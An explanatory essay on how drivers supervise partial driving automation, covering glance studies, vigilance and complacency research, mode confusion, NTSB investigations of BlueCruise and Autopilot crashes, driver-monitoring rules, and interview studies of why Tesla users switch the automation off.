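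The average share of time drivers spend watching the road can hide dangerously long glances away from it. Suppose that over 50 seconds, one driver looks away ten times for one second each, and another looks away twice for five seconds each. Both watch the road 80% of the time. At 20 m/s, the second driver travels 100 m during each glance away, which is enough for a vehicle to cut in and brake without her seeing it.

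Researchers either code glances by hand from cabin video or use an eye tracker. For a long time, trackers were too intrusive or unreliable for everyday driving. In *A reference model for driver attention in automation*, Morando, Victor and Dozza used one that worked well in real traffic.

Cars with gaze monitoring measure the same thing more crudely. The Munich simulator used rules from current European regulation and crash-test ratings. It warned drivers when they looked away from the road centre for five continuous seconds, or for ten seconds in total within any 30. A driver who kept each glance under five seconds could look away for almost a third of the time without a warning. Drivers could cancel a warning for a single long glance by looking back for only 0.2 seconds, which is too short to judge what several vehicles are doing.

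The UN regulation behind the first rule lets a car use head posture when it cannot track the eyes. Head posture is a weak substitute because a driver's head can face forward while they look at the dashboard. For this reason, *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, a study on real roads, treats looking at the dashboard and watching the road as separate states. Even good gaze data can't show what a driver has noticed, and some drivers have crashed while looking at the road.

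### What changes when the automation is on

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) compared where real drivers looked before they switched off Autopilot with where they looked during the manual driving that followed. The study covered 290 disengagements, all on the motorway and none in an emergency.

With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less, and their glances away were longer. They made fewer off-road glances that help with driving. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances went down or to the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. A second-hand account, *important issue with teslas autopilot* (2021), reports that in manual driving the figure was 4% and drivers used their mirrors more.

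Drivers did not make up for the longer glances away by looking at the road for longer in between. For example, a driver who repeatedly looks at the road for four seconds and then away for one would have her eyes off the road 20% of the time. If her glances away grew to 1.5 seconds and her looks at the road stayed the same, that share would rise to 27%.

Drivers chose when to switch Autopilot off, which weakens the comparison. Someone about to leave the motorway will check her mirrors more whether or not Autopilot has just been on, so the automation may not explain the whole difference. Morando and colleagues also class glances down and to the centre as unrelated to driving, but in a Tesla whose only display is the central screen, some of those glances would be checks on the speed or on Autopilot.

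Other studies had similar findings. Gaspar and Carney, in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, also observed everyday driving. They found that with partial automation on, drivers took longer single glances away from the road and spent more total time looking away when they made several glances in quick succession. *The distraction potential of driving a partially automated vehicle* followed drivers through roadworks, where they should have looked ahead more. With partial automation on, they looked at the touchscreen more before the roadworks and kept doing so inside them. They didn't spend more time looking at the road ahead when the roadworks began.

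More recent work suggests that drivers watch the road much less under automation when they have something else to do. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tested 34 people in a French simulator. Although the automation was conditional (Level 3), participants had no other task and had to stay focused on the drive. The share of time they spent looking outside did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. By contrast, in a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, cited in the same paper, drivers with other tasks available looked at the road 41% of the time under automation and 75% when driving manually.

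Inside the car, Cai's participants did shift their attention. With automation on, the share of time they spent looking at a tablet was about 1.6 times as large, and the share they spent looking at the speedometer was about a third as large. (One passage of the paper reverses the speedometer result, but its statistical tables show a fall.) The tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so participants were partly supervising the automation when they looked at it. They also looked at the central mirror more, the opposite of the MIT finding. People may show better habits in a simulator, where they know someone is recording their eyes, than on a daily commute.

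*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* reviews research suggesting that during hands-off partial automation, drivers look around more widely, but look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at the areas that matter for safety. Looking around more widely is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

Drivers' responses to hazards also change. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town by day and at night, both by hand and with hands-off partial automation. The drivers met pedestrians walking towards the road and oncoming cars about to turn across their path. Some of these became real hazards, while others stopped in time. Drivers knew that the automation would not respond to any of them.

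Most people reacted before the situation became dangerous when driving by hand, but tended to wait until it was dangerous when the automation was on. One likely reason is that a driver with her foot on the accelerator can ease off slightly as a precaution, while a supervising driver has to decide whether to switch the system off. Lee and colleagues also asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, which probably encouraged them to wait. Many owners would do much the same without being asked, because they paid for the automation.

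### Watching the automation itself

In dense traffic, the commuter can spare only an occasional look at the display, so it helps to know which checks are worth one.

A driver should check the mode icon most when the mode may have just changed, such as after braking, steering firmly, pressing a button or hearing a chime, and less often while nothing is happening. The icon confirms only that the system is on. In some of the failures that Nkusi and colleagues included in the Munich simulator, the display still showed the automation as active while the car failed to respond to the situation ahead.

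The set speed matters most when the vehicle ahead might pull out and leave the car free to accelerate. If traffic is moving at 40 km/h and the display still shows 100, the driver should notice before the vehicle ahead begins to pull out.

The picture of the vehicle ahead is useful, but drivers can read too much into it. If the commuter can see a van in her lane and the display shows an empty road, she has good reason to take over. But when the display does show a vehicle, it may not be the one directly ahead of her. If a motorcycle slips in between her car and the van, the icon may still represent the van, and a simple icon looks the same for either vehicle. On displays that draw all the surrounding traffic, a vehicle can appear even though the car isn't following it.

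When another car cuts in, the driver will learn more by watching the gap and feeling whether her own car slows down than by checking the display. At 60 km/h, she travels nearly 17 m during a one-second look at the display, with her eyes off the car that cut in.

A driver can monitor much of the automation's behaviour without looking inside the car. She feels braking through her body and, in a hands-on system, steering through the wheel. If brake lights come on ahead and her car keeps its speed, the automation may be responding late. Other early signs of trouble are a slow drift towards one side of the lane, repeated small steering corrections on a straight road, and acceleration towards a gap that is already closing. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's automation and found that erratic steering was one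 reason they switched it off. Some also switched it off earlier because they anticipated a failure.

Anticipation helps because the driver can compare what the car does with what it should do. If she sees the queue bunching up and expects the car to slow down, she will quickly notice when it doesn't. Without that expectation, she probably won't notice until the vehicle ahead looks alarmingly close.

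### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about which automated functions are active, such as thinking that the system is on when it is off, or that both steering and speed control are active when only one is. It is dangerous because the driver only supervises, leaving steering or speed control to a system that isn't providing it.

Suppose the commuter is doing 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 m behind the van. A moment ago she tapped the brake to let someone merge, which put ACC on standby, and she hasn't noticed. The van now brakes gently at 2 m/s². Ignoring the slight slowing of a coasting car, this is how hard she must brake to avoid hitting it:

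| How long she waits for ACC to act | Gap left | Closing speed | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 0 m/s | 2.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 16 m | 4 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 7.75 m | 7 m/s | 5.2 m/s² |

For the first two seconds, her mistake does almost no harm, and she has little sign that anything is wrong. After that, the situation quickly gets worse. A driver who knew she was in control would probably have lifted her foot off the accelerator as soon as the van's brake lights came on.

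Displays can make the mistake easier. Many use one symbol for several states and change only its colour, and the colours differ between cars. Grey means standby for Ford's ACC. In the Leeds simulator that Lee and colleagues used, a grey steering wheel meant the automation was unavailable, and a yellow one meant it was available but not on. In Munich, white meant available. All three used green for active, but Tesla's steering icon is blue. A driver who switches between her own car and a rental has to relearn these meanings.

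Messages don't solve the problem if they disappear too soon. The Munich display showed each change in a text box for three seconds, and a driver checking a mirror and the next lane could miss it. AAA's drivers could miss deactivation alerts too. A sound helps, but the cabin may be noisy, and the driver has to recognize which of the car's many chimes she heard.

A driver can also forget that some of the automation is still on, such as cruise control after she cancels the steering. In the Leeds simulator, the automation switched itself back on after ten seconds if the driver didn't do so first. That was part of the experiment, but it illustrates why a driver should check the mode after any change and not assume that her last action determined it.

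### A useful scan in dense traffic

A scan is the pattern in which a driver moves her eyes around the scene. In the moderate-traffic example, she has time for ten looks in ten seconds: five at the gap ahead, two at each adjacent lane and one at the display. That is a reasonable starting point, but she shouldn't follow it on a fixed schedule. She should look back sooner at anything close or changing, and return to the road ahead between looks elsewhere.

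In dense traffic, the scan should include:

- Several vehicles ahead. If each driver brakes one second after the one in front, the brake lights of the third vehicle ahead come on two seconds before those of the vehicle directly in front. She can often see them through windows or along the outside of a bend. Behind a lorry she cannot, so a longer gap is worth more there.
- Merging lanes and the places where lanes end. A car running out of road has to go somewhere, whether or not it is indicating. She should also look for the reason why a lane is emptying, since vehicles leaving it may be avoiding something stopped.
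- The front wheels of vehicles alongside, and any gap that their drivers might move into. A wheel 0.8 m from the line and moving sideways at 0.5 m/s will reach it in 1.6 seconds.
- The mirrors. They show whether a driver behind is too close for her to brake hard safely, and whether a motorcycle is coming up between the lanes. This information goes out of date quickly: a vehicle travelling 5 m/s faster than she is gains 25 m in five seconds. An empty space beside her five seconds ago may no longer be a way out.
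- The mode and set speed. She should check these when the traffic ahead is steady and after any input that could have changed them. If a merge or cut-in is developing, the display can wait, and she should be ready to brake whatever it shows.

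## Why do drivers fail to step in when they should?

Drivers fail to step in when they are not looking, when they look but don't recognise the danger, or when they recognise it and wait for the car to deal with it. Suppose the van ahead of the commuter pulls out and reveals a stationary car. If she is reading a message, she doesn't see it. If she glances up, she may see its rear lights and assume it is moving with the rest of the traffic. Or she may see that it has stopped but not brake, because her own car has slowed for everything else that month.

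These failures need different remedies. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can detect that she is reading, but not what she has understood or what she expects her car to do.

### Why attention fades

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their shifts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement, and it affects even people trying hard to concentrate.

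While the automation works, almost nothing a driver sees requires her to act, which makes it hard to keep watching properly. The comparison with Mackworth's dial is loose, because a busy motorway gives her far more to look at.

Complacency means watching a system less closely than it warrants because it has worked well so far. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did several simulated flight tasks at once while monitoring an automated system that handled another. Those whose system had constant reliability missed many more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People who only had to monitor the system hardly showed this effect. Complacency therefore seems to depend partly on what else competes for attention, which for a driver can include a phone and a navigation screen.

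Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, described the wider problem. Engineers automate the tasks they understand well and leave people the ones they couldn't automate. Those people also have to monitor the system, which people do badly, and they lose the practice that keeps their skills sharp. When the automation reaches its limit, the operator has to take over in a situation that is almost by definition unusual. In a car, the automation handles steady following and leaves the driver to deal with events such as a stopped vehicle in the dark.

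Better automation doesn't necessarily make driving more dangerous. Suppose the commuter's car has to slow down for something 8,000 times a year. In the invented figures below, she watches less closely as failures become rarer.

| How often the car fails to slow | Failures per year | Share she doesn't catch | Uncaught failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 50 | 160 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 1 time in 800 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
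| 1 time in 8,000 | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |

In this example, improving the car from poor to fairly good makes driving slightly less safe, because the driver's attention falls faster than the failure rate. Making the car very good still makes driving much safer, even though she misses a larger share of the remaining failures. Bainbridge's argument is strongest against systems that work well enough for drivers to relax but fail often enough to make relaxing dangerous. It is hard to say where present systems fall without knowing how often they fail.

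### Looking without recognising the danger

From far away, a stopped car looks much like a moving one. If its hazard lights are off, a driver has to notice that its image is growing. The image widens at a rate equal to the car's width times the closing speed, divided by the distance squared. A common estimate of the slowest growth people can notice is 0.003 radians per second. At a closing speed of 33.4 m/s (75 mph), a car 1.75 m wide reaches that rate at a distance of √(1.75 × 33.4 ÷ 0.003), or about 140 m, when the driver is only about four seconds away.

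A quick glance during those four seconds may not be enough, especially if she isn't expecting a stopped car. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could usually detect it in less than half a second. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious. A driver whose car has handled everything for weeks is much closer to the 1% condition.

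Looking away can also slow drivers' responses after they look back at the road. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which NTSB also cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers had looked back. Drivers who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none of them crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. They were driving by hand, so automation did not cause the delay. They apparently needed time to work out what was happening, which left them less time to brake.

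### Seeing the danger and waiting

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that drivers can watch a hazard and still do nothing. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised automation that handled the car reliably for about 30 minutes behind another vehicle. That vehicle then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond.

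Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a group this size, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

Victor and colleagues attributed this failure to the drivers' expectations. These drivers were looking in the right place and had been told what the car could not do, but it had performed well for half an hour, and that influenced them more than those instructions. They expected the car to cope and did not understand that they needed to act.

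Drivers fail to step in partly because the evidence that the automation has missed a hazard arrives late, and waiting for it uses up the room to brake, as with a late response to a cut-in. Suppose the commuter is travelling at 20 m/s when a cut-out reveals a stopped car 60 m ahead. Her car could still stop at a firm 4 m/s² if it started braking with 50 m left, so for the first half second she can't tell from its inaction whether it has missed the stopped car. If she brakes one second after that point, she has 30 m left and must brake at 6.7 m/s², which is hard but possible. If she waits another second, she has 10 m left and can't stop in time.

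The 28% figure is better evidence that drivers can fail in this way than of how often they do. Drivers on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let them get hurt, and some may not have thought a rubbish bag worth braking for. Both would make them slower to act than on a real road. But these drivers had used the system for only half an hour, while owners have months to learn to expect it to brake.

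### What drivers learn from reminders

Two groups of researchers at MIT and IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, have followed drivers through a month with partial automation. Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent a Volvo S90 to ten people and compared their use of Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, over four weeks. By the end, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. NTSB also cites Reagan and colleagues (2025), who found that drivers did considerably more besides driving when they used a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than when they used an older one from the same carmaker.

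Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, looked at how drivers responded to attention reminders. They gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after an hour and a half of training. At that time, Autopilot in these cars checked for attention only through turning force on the steering wheel. If it felt none, it escalated in stages:

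- A small picture of grey hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen, with no sound. This usually lasted up to 15 seconds.
- The hands turned red, the light flashed faster, and the car sounded a tone, followed by two tones.
- A large warning appeared with a continuous tone. The car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles (19,571 km) with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent stage. The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' estimates, which account for differences between drivers.

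| Week | Silent reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Escalated reminders fell, which was an improvement in one sense, but drivers also set off more silent reminders. In the periods around those reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time spent on activities unrelated to driving and time spent looking down or over the shoulder each rose by 9 points.

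Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned roughly how long they could do something else before the car made a noise, and touched the wheel in time to prevent it. Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put their hands back on the wheel in both the first and the last week, but in the last week they took them off again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped.

The wheel sensor did not reliably detect whether drivers were holding the wheel. In 52% of the silent reminders for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers could also satisfy the sensor without holding the wheel or looking at the road. They used a knee or another part of the body 126 times, and turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel 554 times.

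The silent reminder to pay attention drew drivers' eyes away from the road because it appeared on the screen. They looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time just before a reminder but only 56% during it, while time spent looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%.

Most drivers will never need a lockout, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 recorded. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes.

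The study has several limits. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and all were new to both the car and Autopilot. The researchers analysed only the moments around reminders, and in about a third of these they could not code where drivers were looking because of darkness or sunglasses. Tesla has since added the cabin camera to its monitoring, so the exact sequence of reminders is out of date, but drivers probably still learn how the system behaves, because any fixed rule can be learned.

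### San Antonio

Just before 10 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E along Interstate 10 in San Antonio with BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, switched on. He was half an hour into his trip home to Houston and was following directions to a charging station. The car was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford driver nor his car had braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

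The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. The driver of a car ahead had seen it and changed lanes, but NTSB found that she was too far in front of the Ford for her lane change to have suddenly revealed the Honda.

The driver monitoring system had warned him with a message and a chime 29 seconds before the crash, and again 8 seconds before it. Each time, he had been looking away continuously for at least five seconds. The camera then recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

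| Time before impact | Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked up 3.6 seconds before impact, when he was about 120 m from the Honda. He would have needed all of that distance to stop if he had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 8 m/s². This was therefore roughly his last chance to stop in his lane, but he looked for only 0.4 seconds, and the Honda's image had only just begun to grow noticeably. When he next looked up, he was 53 m away and could at best have tried to swerve. He later told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

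The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds. As in the Munich simulator, looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer. Each of his glances at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for a single glance at an in-car device. NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, though the first of these glances must have begun slightly earlier.

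In its formal finding of probable cause, NTSB said the driver failed to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. It also listed as causes the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 g/dL, nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment, which may be why he had stopped.

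### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise in another Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out, died.

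The NTSB estimated from a hospital test several hours after the crash that the Ford driver's blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment.

The monitoring system warned the driver 26 seconds before the crash. It recorded her eyes as directed at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a photograph taken by the system's camera two seconds before impact shows her left hand around what looks like a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. She may have been looking at the phone rather than the road.

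Investigators repeated the pose in a similar car. Whenever their test driver looked at a phone held above the steering wheel, upright or sideways, the software recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera is on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't detect an object above the wheel that blocks his view ahead.

The driver of a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. Two seconds before the crash, the Ford's sensors were still tracking a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, about 71 m ahead and already in the next lane. They registered a stationary vehicle in the Ford's path only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds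 before impact.

This may have been a cut-out, but NTSB could not tell, because the car had saved only the last two seconds of data before the crash and the Genesis might have changed lanes before then. With nothing in the way, a driver going 71 mph could have seen the Elantra about five seconds before reaching it, and a driver going 45 mph could have seen it nearly eight seconds before.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the driver did not respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, likely by her phone. It linked the distraction to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise also contributed. That function would have read the roadworks signs, but drivers could leave it off or set it to allow 20 mph above the limit.

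### Stopped vehicles in heavier traffic

These crashes did not happen in traffic jams. A witness described traffic in San Antonio as sparse, and police in Philadelphia recorded no congestion or queue. The NTSB points out that drivers in rush-hour traffic anticipate sudden queues, whereas these drivers had little reason to expect a stationary car. The crashes are therefore weak evidence of how well people supervise automation in a jam.

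The two crashes show that, at motorway speed, the driver may be the only protection against hitting a stopped vehicle. Both cars were going too fast for their adaptive cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle. NTSB puts the limit at 65 mph, and NHTSA puts it slightly lower. Emergency braking is a separate system without that limit, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach the confidence needed to brake in these conditions. A commuter in fast, dense traffic likewise depends on her own eyes when she reaches the back of a queue.

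An earlier crash, in Culver City, California, was closer to her commute. On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was behind another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405, travelling at about 21 mph (34 km/h) with its cruise control set to 80 mph. The vehicle ahead moved right, revealing a fire engine parked across the lane. The Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and hit the fire engine three or four seconds later, at about 31 mph (50 km/h).

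Nobody was hurt, largely because the car had been going slowly. The vehicle ahead had hidden the fire engine until late, and once it moved out of the lane, no other vehicle was keeping the Tesla's speed down. The driver didn't brake, and the wheel sensor had detected his hands for only 51 seconds of the last 14 minutes or so. The investigators blamed his inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against, and a design that let him stop paying attention.

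### What monitoring systems have to detect

Driver monitoring rules differ most in how they treat short, repeated glances. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, requires a camera-based monitor for its top ratings. According to the NTSB, the system must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The driver must look at the road for two full seconds to reset that count. The tests also include a phone held against the top part of the steering wheel, much as the driver in Philadelphia was probably holding hers.

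In San Antonio, the three-second rule would have brought the final warning forward by at least two seconds, to about ten seconds before impact. Under the ten-second rule, the driver's glances would also have counted towards a total, and none of his looks at the road in the last five seconds was long enough to reset it, so a warning might have continued while he glanced up and down. He would have had far more time to recognise the Honda, though nobody can know whether he would have done so.

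Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary for carmakers, but UN Regulation 171 sets binding rules for partial automation in the European Union and other countries that apply it. The five-second limit in the Munich simulator came from this regulation, which also requires warnings to escalate if the driver doesn't respond. The EU has also required cameras or similar systems that warn of distraction in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not the automation is on.

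The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA presented early results from its research in November 2025 and told investigators that it had the expertise to write a standard itself. IIHS has rated carmakers' safeguards since 2024, and its ratings consider whether a system detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand. Congress also set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving. NHTSA missed that deadline, and at the time of the NTSB report it had no date for even a proposed rule.

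Tesla's position on phones has been less clear than its manuals suggest. The manuals have told drivers never to use a handheld device with Autopilot's features on, but in December 2025 Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on X that the latest version of FSD would allow texting, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most American states ban texting at the wheel, even if the car's monitoring system allows it. Allowing it also doesn't make drivers any better at noticing when another vehicle cuts in.

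### Blaming the driver or the design

The case for blaming the drivers is strong. Ford clearly instructs drivers to watch the road. The man in San Antonio had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so he probably knew this. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had "adequate opportunity" to see the stopped vehicles and at least start to avoid them. The woman in Philadelphia was drunk and driving 27 mph over the limit, which would have been dangerous in any car.

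Ford also defended the limits of the automation. It told NTSB that it had to allow for the risk of false braking and that it believed its approach was in line with the industry's. On this view, the car does as much as its sensors reasonably allow, and the driver has agreed to do the rest.

Critics of the design argue that people can't keep that agreement for long. Carmakers have known about the vigilance decrement and complacency for decades. Drivers can easily discount a warning in a manual after months in which nothing has gone wrong, and in Victor's experiment even explicit instructions half an hour earlier didn't prevent drivers from waiting. The NTSB also cites an IIHS survey in which the share of owners comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Differences that large suggest that design and marketing matter as well as human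 weakness, although different cars also attract different buyers.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing who is to blame for a crash with who can prevent one. A driver who kills someone while reading a screen is responsible for not looking. But carmakers and regulators can foresee that some drivers will do this, and they can change the driver-monitoring system in every new car more readily than every owner's attention span. The San Antonio crash is the better argument for changing it, because a sober driver who knew the system spent most of the last five seconds before impact looking at a screen, and the monitoring software classed him as attentive.

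In a press release, NTSB (2026) quoted its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, calling for stronger standards and better oversight. The agency can't order changes, but it made six new recommendations:

- Ford should make its monitor count repeated short glances, recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight and warn sooner.
- Ford should require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is on, and tighten how far above the speed limit drivers can set its speed-limiting function.
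- NHTSA should require comparable driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.
- NHTSA should require those cars to record how the automation and its safety systems were working before a crash.
- NHTSA should require them to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an owners' forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from investigators after a month.
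- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle.

Better monitoring would mainly help with drivers who aren't looking. To keep drivers ready to act, the NTSB favours designs that give them something to do. It cites research on shared-steering systems, which hold the car less precisely in the centre of the lane and let the driver move it within the lane without fighting the system. The driver can feel that the car needs help, and stays more involved. This works only with hands on the wheel, so carmakers would have to give up part of the hands-free driving they sell.

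## Why do drivers switch the automation off?

Drivers mostly switch the automation off to do something it can't do, such as leaving the motorway, or because they expect it to handle the next few seconds badly. They also do it because they dislike how the car drives, because a passenger is nervous, or because they enjoy driving. Few of the disengagements researchers have recorded were last-moment attempts to avoid a crash.

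### What Tesla users say

Nordhoff and De Winter asked 103 Tesla users whether and why they switched the automation off, and when it switched itself off. Most of them (82%) had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla released to owners for testing. The rest had only Autopilot. From the answers, the researchers built a model with three parties:

- The driver watches the car and the road ahead, and switches the automation off if she doubts that it will cope.
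- The automation switches itself off if its sensors suggest that the driver isn't attentive, if she drives too fast for it, or if it can't handle the conditions.
- Other people, such as passengers and the drivers behind, influence the driver when she thinks the car is frightening or annoying them.

Earlier models had mostly left other people out. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, went back to the same interviews and counted how often each of 35 reasons came up. These are some of them:

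| Reason | Mentions | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and other road users | 149 | Steering around a pothole that the car hadn't detected |
| Expected failure | 138 | Taking over before a turn across traffic instead of finding out whether the car could manage it |
| Slip roads, merges and splits | 87 | A new lane opened and the car moved into it for no reason |
| Heavy, complex traffic | 80 | Leaving FSD Beta off when there were many cars around |
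| Bad weather | 75 | Switching Autopilot off until a rainstorm had passed |
| Uncomfortable passengers | 28 | Not wanting to make a sudden correction with family in the car |
| Sudden hard braking | 25 | The car dropped from 80 to 40 mph on a clear road |
| Unnatural behaviour | 22 | The car did the right thing, but later than the driver would have |
| Angry drivers nearby | 12 | Someone was following closely and the car might brake for nothing |
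| Fatigue or alcohol | 7 | Feeling too tired to supervise |

The counts give only a rough ranking. A computer program searched the transcripts for pairs of keywords within ten words of each other, so one talkative person could add several mentions. The program also missed some mentions. It counted only 2 for embarrassment, although Nordhoff listed a reason only if at least five people had mentioned it. The highest count, 186 for miscellaneous turning manoeuvres, may include some mentions of turning the system off.

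Users who expected the automation to fail often didn't want to wait and see whether it would. One was fairly sure that the car would stop behind slowing traffic, but it braked so late that this user took over about 80% of the time. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some of these interventions were probably unnecessary, but the user couldn't safely wait to find out.

Several users left FSD Beta off when they were tired because supervising it was harder work than driving. This seems to depend partly on how often the system needs help. One user who found FSD Beta too much like babysitting was happy to use Autopilot on the freeway to worry less. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 628 people who used partial automation at least monthly. Of these, 76% said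 they switched it off when they didn't trust it, but only 22% did so when they became sleepy. Sleepiness makes people worse at both supervising and driving, and switching the automation off doesn't make them more alert.

Drivers sometimes switched the automation off because of their passengers. One user's wife had threatened divorce over any further use of FSD Beta with her in the car. Other users worried that people outside the car might honk at a hesitant lane change or think the driver was drunk. Some drivers took over to be polite, even though the car was doing nothing dangerous.

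### Heavy traffic in the interviews

Nordhoff's list includes seven kinds of road and weather conditions. In six of them, users reported that they had switched the automation off and that it had also switched itself off. For example, Tesla's software could hand back control in heavy rain or where lane markings disappeared. In heavy traffic, users switched the system off, but nobody described it switching itself off because the road was crowded, so drivers had to decide for themselves when there was too much traffic.

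Users who left FSD Beta off on busy roads mostly did so because its mistakes mattered more there. One user would have let it continue on an empty freeway at two in the morning, but usually had to step in because other cars were around. Another used it only in places "where I would feel comfortable training a brand-new driver", which ruled out busy streets.

Two other users switched the automation off in dense traffic because of the gaps around them. One was in queues where everyone else was leaving about four feet (1.2 m) between cars. This user switched Autopilot off, gave up some safety margin by moving closer to the car ahead, and switched it on again. The other switched the automation off when someone was close behind, for fear that the car would brake without cause and get hit.

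This is thin evidence about why commuters switch automation off in motorway jams. The heavy-traffic category concerned FSD Beta, which users were often testing on city streets with junctions and pedestrians. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through Tesla forums and social media. Their average age was 42, 91% were men, and nearly a third were engineers. They may tolerate more failures than ordinary owners, or go looking for them. Nobody checked their explanations against data from their cars. Tesla has also replaced FSD Beta, so many of the complaints are out of date, although a nervous passenger can be a reason to take over from any version.

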